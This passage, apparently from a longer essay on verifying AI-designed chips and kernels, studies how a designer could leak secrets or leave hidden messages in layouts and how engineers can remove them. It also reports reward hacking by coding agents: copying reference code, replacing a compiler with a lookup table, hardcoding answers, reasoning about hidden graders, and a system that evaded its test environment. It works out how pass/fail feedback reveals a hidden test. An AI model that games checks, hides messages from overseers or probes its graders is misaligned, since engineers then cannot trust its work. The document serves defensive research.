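The marks are also hard to find. Kahng and Liu assume that a thief knows the whole method but not the key. They tried 5,000 wrong keys on each design, and none matched more than 74% of the marks in the cell order or the clock network. The correct key matched at least 96.9% in the finished layouts. An engineer who suspected an AI designer of using the same method would also lack the key, and without it a marked pair of cells looks like any other pair.

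### When a secret makes the choice

A watermark is the same in every copy of a chip and never changes, so it can carry only what the designer knew when it finished the design. The designer can leak secret data that arrives later if the specification permits several outputs and the design uses that data to select one.

Suppose a chip stores a secret bit h, and its specification allows a certain output to be 0 or 1. Under the specification, the output reveals nothing about h, because both values are possible whatever h is. A circuit that always outputs h also satisfies the specification, since h is always 0 or 1, but it reveals the secret to anyone who sees the output. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an almost identical example.

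Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. Refinement means replacing a specification with a more definite design that does only what the specification allows. It works by removing possible runs. In the example, the specification allows four:

| Secret h | Output | Allowed by the specification | Possible in the circuit that outputs h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
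| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Removing runs can't break a rule that applies to each run separately. If no run allowed by the specification gives two units the memory port at once, no run of the refined design does either. But removing runs can break secrecy, which depends on comparing runs. An output of 0 hides the secret h only if the system could also have produced a 0 with h = 1. The refined circuit can't, so an output of 0 reveals that h is not 1.

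Clarkson and Schneider use the term "hyperproperties" for requirements on the whole set of runs. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another example, and a refinement could break it by removing the fast runs and keeping the slow ones. McIver and Morgan (2003) argue that this isn't really a paradox, because refinement preserves only some properties, and ordinary refinement doesn't preserve a program's speed either.

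In a chip, this could happen in the arbiter from the section on hardware without a reference. When two units request the memory port at the same time, the written rules allow the arbiter to serve either one first. The designer could make the order depend on a secret bit. The arbiter would still satisfy every rule, and a program running on one of the units could work out the bit from how long it waited. In a kernel, the choice between two acceptable roundings could similarly depend on a secret.

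### Checking what an observer can learn

Engineers can prevent this kind of leak by specifying exactly one permitted result for each input that an observer can see, so that the secret can't affect the result. Refinement preserves this requirement because removing some of the allowed runs can't make the rest look different to the observer if they all looked the same before. For the arbiter, the engineers would have to fix the order of service in advance, and would lose any speed it could have gained by adapting the order to the work in progress.

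Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, still allows one version of a program to replace another but changes the rule for doing so. He divides the program's data into a visible part v and a hidden part h, and tracks the "shadow", the set of values that h could still have as far as an observer can tell. A new version may replace an old one only if it never makes this set smaller.

For example, let h be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and let the specification say "choose any of these values for v". The observer learns nothing from v, so the shadow is {0, 1, 2, 3}. Three possible programs then fare differently:

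- "Set v to 0" leaves the shadow unchanged, so the rule accepts it.
- "Set v to the remainder of h divided by 2" shrinks the shadow to {0, 2} or {1, 3}, so the rule rejects it.
- "Set v to h" shrinks the shadow to a single value, so the rule rejects it too.

The rule counts a program as leaking h even if it sets v to h and immediately overwrites v with 0. Morgan shows that the usual methods of rearranging programs would otherwise allow a later step to recover the overwritten value. He therefore assumes that the observer sees every intermediate value of v and every branch the program takes, so the rule can reject some programs whose final output reveals nothing. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, has since used Morgan's solution in Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs.

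Morgan's rule covers the values and steps of a program but not how long the steps take. Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, include timing in their proofs. Their framework, Parfait, applies to hardware security modules, which are small devices that store secret keys and use them for tasks such as signing messages. The proofs assume an observer who can set every input wire and read every output wire at each clock tick.

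The proof requires an emulator, an imaginary program that can use the device only as its specification describes. The emulator must reproduce everything the real device's wires do. If it can, the wires reveal nothing beyond what the specification allows, because the emulator has access to nothing else.

Suppose a device compares a password with the stored one character by character and stops at the first mismatch. A guess whose first three characters are correct takes longer to fail than a guess with none correct. The specification outputs only "wrong", so the emulator can't determine how long to wait, and the proof fails. The device passes if it always compares every character, but then it no longer saves time by stopping early.

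One of Parfait's proofs covers 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of Verilog, and shows that they leak no more than a 40-line specification allows. If the proof tools are sound, an engineer needs to read only the specification and a description of how to communicate with the device. After the first proofs, moving an application to a different processor took two hours of a developer's time.

The guarantee doesn't cover power consumption, radio emissions or temperature, so a circuit that draws more power when a key bit is 1 could still pass. The processors are also simple, and Athalye and colleagues say that fast processors that execute instructions out of order would need new methods. A large AI accelerator would probably be difficult to verify too.

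Proofs that cover both software and hardware are especially relevant when an AI system designs both. Athalye attributes timing leaks to interactions between a program, its compiler and the processor. On the ARM Cortex-M3 processor, the time a multiplication takes depends on the numbers being multiplied, so a program that seems to always take the same time can leak a secret. An AI designer could similarly split a leak between a kernel and a multiplier, each of which would look harmless to engineers who checked it alone.

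### Leaving less to choose

Engineers can reduce the number of choices left open in a design without knowing what it might reveal. The most direct way is to specify more, such as a fixed output for every excluded input, a fixed number of clock cycles for every calculation, and cleared memory after every kernel. Hallman, Landoll and colleagues note in *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance* that a complete and trusted model of a circuit would allow a proof that it contains no unwanted functions. However, such models generally exist only for certain critical components.

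When an AI system rewrites an existing circuit, the old circuit already provides a complete model. Engineers can leave all input constraints out of the equivalence proof, so that the new circuit has to match the old one even on inputs that should never arrive. But this also rules out legitimate optimizations, such as removing the small multiplier's top bit when the rest of the chip never sends it two 3s.

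A complete functional model does not describe the layout, so engineers need other ways to remove a message that an AI designer has left there. They can have a trusted tool produce the layout again. Kahng and colleagues considered the same procedure as an attack on watermarks, in which a thief solves the design problem from scratch. They concluded that nothing could stop the attack directly, and relied on the effort of repeating all the later design steps to deter the thief.

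How much hidden information the tool removes depends on what it starts from. If it starts from the function alone, it produces the same layout whichever of the N designs the AI submitted, so it removes all log₂ N bits that the choice of design could carry. If it starts from the AI's netlist, it may preserve much of the structure and anything hidden there.

Starting from the function also discards the designer's structural improvements. This would have mattered little for AlphaEvolve's 2025 TPU circuit, because ordinary synthesis tools found the same improvement independently. It would matter much more for PrefixRL's adder, which is smaller because of how it groups the carries. A tool that started again from "add these two numbers" would discard that grouping.

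Engineers can preserve more of the design by randomising only the choices that hardly affect its quality. Trusted software has to make these random choices after the AI has finished, for example by randomly choosing the order of each pair of interchangeable cells. Asking the AI for 20 correct designs and picking one at random isn't enough, because the AI could put the same message in all 20.

A light shuffle leaves much of the message intact. If the software reverses each of 1,000 two-way choices with a probability of 10%, the designer can still send up to about 531 bits by using an error-correcting code, which repeats information so that a reader can repair the damage. The formula for each choice is

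1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a reversal. It reaches zero only at p = 0.5, when the final order no longer depends on the designer's choice at all. Koushanfar and Hong protected their watermarks with error-correcting codes for the same reason, and Kahng and Liu report that an attacker has to disturb a layout broadly to weaken theirs.

Kahng and Liu's key sets the marked choices in an effectively random way, and this changed wire length and power by less than 1%. Using this remedy to randomise the same kinds of choices should have about the same effect. The software can only randomise choices it knows about, though, and an inventive designer may have found others.

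Human reviewers can also limit this freedom by accepting only small edits to a trusted design and asking for a reason for each. Choosing ten edits among 1,000 possible places still allows about 2.6 × 10^23 combinations, or 78 bits, but that is far less than the 1,000 bits available if each place could be edited or left alone freely. Reviewers can also reject any edit that has no visible benefit. Removing two bits that are always zero would pass this review easily, but the "counterintuitive" TPU circuit of 2026 might not.

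### A designer with no reason to use the freedom

Each of these remedies reduces speed, uses more chip area or takes engineering time. Some might be unnecessary if the designer didn't know its own situation. It would have no reason to leave a message for a successor it doesn't know about, or to spy on what passes through hardware it doesn't recognise as its own.

Hidden messages provide the strongest remaining argument for self-ignorance, stronger than the one from wrong results. A careless designer can easily produce a wrong result, but it won't write a readable message by accident. If a designer makes 128 two-way choices at random, the chance that they spell out a particular message is about 1 in 3 × 10^38. Removing the motive to hide messages would therefore remove nearly all of the danger from them.

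A circuit can leak data even if its designer had no motive to leak it. A self-ignorant designer may well produce a circuit that finishes early for some numbers, because that makes it faster on average. Engineers who need to protect secret data would have to check the circuit's timing in any case.

A designer could also leave a message without any concept of itself. Someone might have tampered with its training data so that it arranges certain cells in a pattern that an outsider can read. To do this, the designer would only need to recognise the type of circuit. Selection could have a similar effect if an AI reviewer happened to approve designs with a certain arrangement more often. A search that kept the approved designs would then favour that arrangement, although nothing in the system planned it.

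With a language model, engineers also can't easily tell whether the ignorance is real, since the specification of a kernel or chip often reveals its purpose. Randomising the layout works whatever the designer knows and appears to have little downside, so it makes sense to do that first. Self-ignorance is most useful where remedies such as randomisation would destroy the improvement. For example, engineers who want PrefixRL's smaller adder have to accept the arrangement the agent chose, and they can do so with more confidence because the agent saw only a grid and its rewards.

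## Whether the designer's knowledge matters when checks are imperfect

A designer that knows how an imperfect check works can aim for wrong designs that the check accepts, but even a designer that knows nothing can reach them by trial and error. Researchers had examples of this long before language models wrote kernels.

### A circuit evolved on a real chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit produced by a genetic algorithm. Such an algorithm scores a population of candidates, then makes the next generation by copying, mixing and randomly changing the better ones. It has no model of electronics or of itself.

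The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used an FPGA, a chip with logic cells that engineers can reconfigure by loading new settings. He gave the algorithm a corner of 10 by 10 cells, with 1,800 bits to set what each cell did and which neighbours it took input from. There was no clock, and each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than one cycle of the tones. Many people thought the task was impossible.

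The first generation was 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference in average output voltage between the two tones. Each new generation kept the best string unchanged and filled the other 49 places with offspring that had an average of 2.7 random bit changes each. The best circuit of the first generation output a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 650 the best circuit responded differently to the two tones, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes in its output had disappeared. Thompson ran 5,000 generations, or roughly 250,000 trials, in two to three weeks.

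Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did, and some of those had no wired path to the output. An engineer reading the circuit diagram would have deleted these unconnected cells, but holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a logic diagram.

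The circuit did what the score measured, so it was not cheating. But it was scored only in one corner of one chip, within about 5 °C of 31 °C. At 43 °C and at 23.5 °C, its output sometimes pulsed to the wrong voltage. In a different corner of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, although another circuit in the population worked almost perfectly there.

An equivalence proof would not have helped with this circuit, because it assumes that cells behave as logic gates, and these did not. Engineers usually avoid the problem by accepting only designs for which the logic model holds, such as RTL with a common clock, and by having trusted tools produce the layout. These restrictions work equally well whether the design comes from a genetic algorithm or a language model.

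### Cheating without a plan

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar stories about software. Several concern GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolving changes to them. In one case, the tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list. In another, the tests compared outputs with files of correct answers. One candidate program deleted those files, and every candidate then got full marks. When a third test limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and used no processor time.

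The closest parallel to a designer that behaves well only during its audit is an experiment by Charles Ofria with small programs that copy themselves. To remove mutations that made the programs copy faster, he had the system measure each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and delete the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Rates stayed flat for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

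Ofria made the inputs random, which helped only partly. Some programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster outside it. Ten independent tests of each mutant would have cut that chance to about one in 1,000. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the real environment and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

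In a language model, this behaviour would look like deception. Here it required only that some programs respond to certain inputs and that a test delete the programs that didn't, so keeping the designer ignorant of itself can't prevent it. However, Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories from 90 submissions, so we can't tell from their collection how often blind search goes wrong.

Reinforcement learning can favour exploits in the same way. *Kevin* reports that small models often copied the PyTorch reference into their answers instead of writing a kernel, and attributes this to the difficulty of the tasks. If 15 of 16 attempts fail and the other one calls PyTorch, only that attempt earns a reward, so training makes such calls more likely. The developers switched to a larger model, but on chains of operations it still rewrote the easy steps and left the computationally intensive ones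 to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functions.

### More search, more hacking

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference by researchers at the company Weco AI, directly measured the effect of search on kernels. The researchers later reprinted it in full as an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark.

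The researchers gave 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. An agent proposed edits, saw how fast the kernel ran on its own, and built on promising versions for 100 steps. The researchers then used the finished kernel to train a complete model, which the agent never saw, and measured the training speed. They called a result reward hacking if the kernel was faster on its own but training was no faster, or if the private evaluation failed. They also tested ten algorithm problems from ALE-Bench, a programming-contest benchmark. The agent saw its score on a few test cases, and the researchers evaluated the result on the full set of test cases. They ran each combination of model, task and setting three times.

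By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the algorithm results were hacks. Without countermeasures, the hack rate for kernels was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini and 84.0% for Claude. After ten steps, the share of kernels that improved in isolation was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that improved training. After 100 steps, the gap was 57.8 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents find most of the real gains early, so later steps increasingly select kernels that exploit the visible score.

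These rates overstate cheating in the ordinary sense. Suppose a correct kernel doubles the speed of an operation that takes 1% of training time. Training gets at most about 0.5% faster, and a small overhead from fitting the kernel into the larger program could cancel that gain. The kernel would then count as a hack under the study's definition, without any cheating. Real exploits, such as switching off the gradients that training needs, also count as hacks, so engineers can't tell from the rates how many of the kernels compute wrong results.

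The researchers also had the agents review their own history for signs of exploitation.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Hacking on kernels | Hacking on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

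Reviewing 15% of steps helped but reviewing 10% or 20% did not, for no obvious reason, so part of the pattern may be chance. Reviews after each new best score helped with kernels but made the algorithm results much worse. An engineer would be unwise to rely on either effect.

In *SpecBench*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. One early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version replaced the compiler with a 2,900-line table of results, which Codex had produced by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the search selected on the visible score, it kept the table and discarded the real compiler.

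Selecting on a hidden score may reverse the trend. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent proposed 99 rewrites of the code that steers another. The rewritten agents worked toward visible scores, but the system kept a rewrite only if it improved results on private data. Over eight days, it kept seven. On kernel tasks, which were not used in the selection, the hacking rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

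That fall amounts to about nine of 38 test cases, so it is promising but not conclusive. Srikanth and colleagues did not identify its cause. A possible cause is a line in the final agent's prompts reminding the model that its solutions face a private test it can't see. If so, knowing that a hidden test exists would improve the designer's behaviour as long as the test's contents stay hidden, which would complicate the case for keeping the designer ignorant.

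The final agent also patched a held-out scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it, but an agent that can repair its scorer can presumably also damage it.

### What hidden tests catch

*SpecBench* compares agents' scores on visible and hidden tests for 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. Nearly every agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, so the benefit of knowing the tests does not simply grow with ability. Outright exploits were rare, and most gaps came from programs whose parts worked separately but failed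 together.

Showing the agents more tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden test pass rates fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. A gap can also appear when the designer isn't trying to game the tests. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs, and its makers had tested it only on valid ones.

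*Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 contest problems and withheld up to ten test cases from each without telling them. On the 145 clearly stated problems, their percentages imply that nine solutions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Four of the nine were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked a special case, rather than hacks. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed the hidden tests as well as the visible ones, because both sets came from the same poor selection of cases. Language models that read the code detected hacks more reliably than the hidden tests did.

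The other nine problems had faulty tests. In one, any pair of numbers meeting certain conditions was correct, but for the input 1 the test accepted only 20250126 and 1. The agents wrote known answers into their code on 22 to 44% of these problems, compared with 0 to 2.1% of the clear ones. Nine problems are very few, but the difference makes sense, because cheating is the only way to pass a test that rejects correct answers. If engineers tighten a kernel test until correct kernels fail, a designer that learns from the test results could start cheating too.

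### How pass-or-fail answers leak a hidden test

A designer that can keep trying a hidden test can learn what it checks. Suppose engineers secretly test kernels on one of 1,024 possible row lengths, and a designer wants to pass with a kernel that is correct for only one length. With one guess at the tested length, the designer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing.

Now suppose the designer may first submit other kernels and learn whether each one passes. It submits a kernel that is right for only the first 512 lengths. If the kernel passes, the secret length is one of those 512, and otherwise it is one of the rest. Each answer halves the possibilities, so ten answers are enough to find the length. If there are five secret lengths, the designer can find them one at a time with about 50 answers, far fewer than the number of candidates AutoKernel tries in a night.

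The general limit follows from counting. Let p be the best chance that a wrong design of a given kind has of passing without feedback. After k answers there are at most 2^k possible records of passes and failures. The designer's final choice depends on the record, and each possible choice has at most a chance p of passing, so the total chance is at most

2^k × p

With p = 1/1,024 and k = 10, this limit reaches 1, and the halving method achieves it.

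Engineers can greatly lower the limit for designs of that kind by closing the test after the first pass. The record of N submissions then shows only which one passed first, if any did, and the limit falls to N × p. With ten submissions, the limit is about 1% instead of 100%. But an agent looking for the fastest kernel keeps trying designs after its first pass, so engineers get this protection only if they reserve the hidden test for finished designs.

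More detailed feedback reveals information about the test faster. A score with 1,000 possible values can carry about ten bits, and showing the designer a failed input reveals part of the test directly. Choosing new inputs for each submission keeps it from learning particular inputs, though the designer can still learn the range they come from.

These are upper limits on what a determined designer could learn, and an ordinary search may learn far less. For example, if Srikanth and colleagues' private grades had three decimal places, 99 of them could have carried almost 1,000 bits, yet the improvements still held up on four outside benchmarks.

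### Secrets that did not hold

Engineers often fail to hide the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark made from real software bugs, for the coding company Cursor. Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions. Its scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the project's history and restricted internet access. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, describes closing the same leak in the project history and then finding several more layers of exploits. The two companies agree that sealing one file is not enough, though both are reporting on their own tests.

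*Multi-step SWE* (2026) takes stronger precautions. Its software rebuilds each program from source and runs it under a user account that can't read the expected answers. It also changes the public tests so that memorised answers fail, for instance by altering account balances in Ethereum blockchain tests.

An agent can still reason about a test it can't read. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "evaluator-aware patching", in which an agent considers hidden tests and graders when choosing its final answer, among the shortcuts coding agents take. *Steering RL Training* notes that many realistic coding tasks name the functions or files that will evaluate the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a July evaluation seemed mainly concerned with how their scorer worked.

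Telling the designer which shortcuts are forbidden is no substitute for blocking them. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) includes such instructions in its prompts for kernel agents but relies on separate code inspection and isolation for enforcement.

### Ignorance of the test and ignorance of self

The case for keeping a designer ignorant is strongest for details of the test. The independent-audit argument is that a pass is better evidence when the designer doesn't know those details. The four kernel hacks that disappeared when Zhang and colleagues removed the input details from the prompts weakly support this. Engineers can hide the final inputs with little harm to the design work, but hiding matrix sizes or counterexamples does much more harm, because the designer needs them to write fast kernels and repair honest mistakes.

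Self-ignorance, by contrast, only removes a motive for sabotage. A reward for speed is enough to motivate most of the exploits above, whether or not the designer knows whose kernel it is writing.

Keeping the designer ignorant of itself may also mean giving up useful training methods and capabilities. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes considered his proposal completely incompatible with reinforcement learning, because an ordinary learning agent represents its own actions as special. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models that write kernels. PrefixRL shows that a weaker form of self-ignorance is compatible with reinforcement learning, since its agent represented its own moves but had no knowledge that chips or AI systems existed. Giving a language model the same ignorance would remove most of what makes it useful.

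None of these experiments gave a designer the same task with and without the knowledge that the result was for itself. Srikanth and colleagues came fairly close when they compared an agent rewriting a copy of its own code with a different agent rewriting the same code. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, with three runs each. They compared only performance and did not test what either agent understood about the copy.

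A better experiment would truthfully tell half the models that a kernel will run their successor, and give all of them a test with a known weakness. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants weaknesses of this kind in 89 computer tasks so that software can detect when a model uses them. If the informed models used the weakness more often, self-knowledge would matter for wrong results as well as hidden messages.

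### Which ignorance to pay for

| Check | What to hide about the check | Is self-ignorance worth a high price? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proof of a complete specification | Nothing | Not for correctness |
| Freivalds's check | The random values, until the result arrives | No |
| Proof of a list of properties | Some properties, until the design is frozen | Rarely, because missing rules also let mistakes through |
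| Kernel tests on sampled inputs | The final inputs and the reason for a failure | Rarely, because search finds the same gaps |
| Numerical tolerance | Little, because a designer can guess it | Rarely, better to derive the tolerance from the computation |
| Harness that shares a process with the kernel | Hiding is unreliable, so separate the processes first | No |
| Review by a language model | The reviewer's instructions and explanations | Sometimes, if the reviewer is the only safeguard |
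| Choice among correct designs | Nothing, because every choice passes | Yes, where randomising would lose the improvement |

For most kernels, engineers should prioritize testing in a separate process and on fresh inputs that they choose after the designer has finished. Both measures also catch accidental errors. Engineers may as well also leave out remarks such as "this kernel will train your successor", since doing so takes no effort. But they should not accept a slower kernel in order to withhold such information, or test less because they have withheld it.
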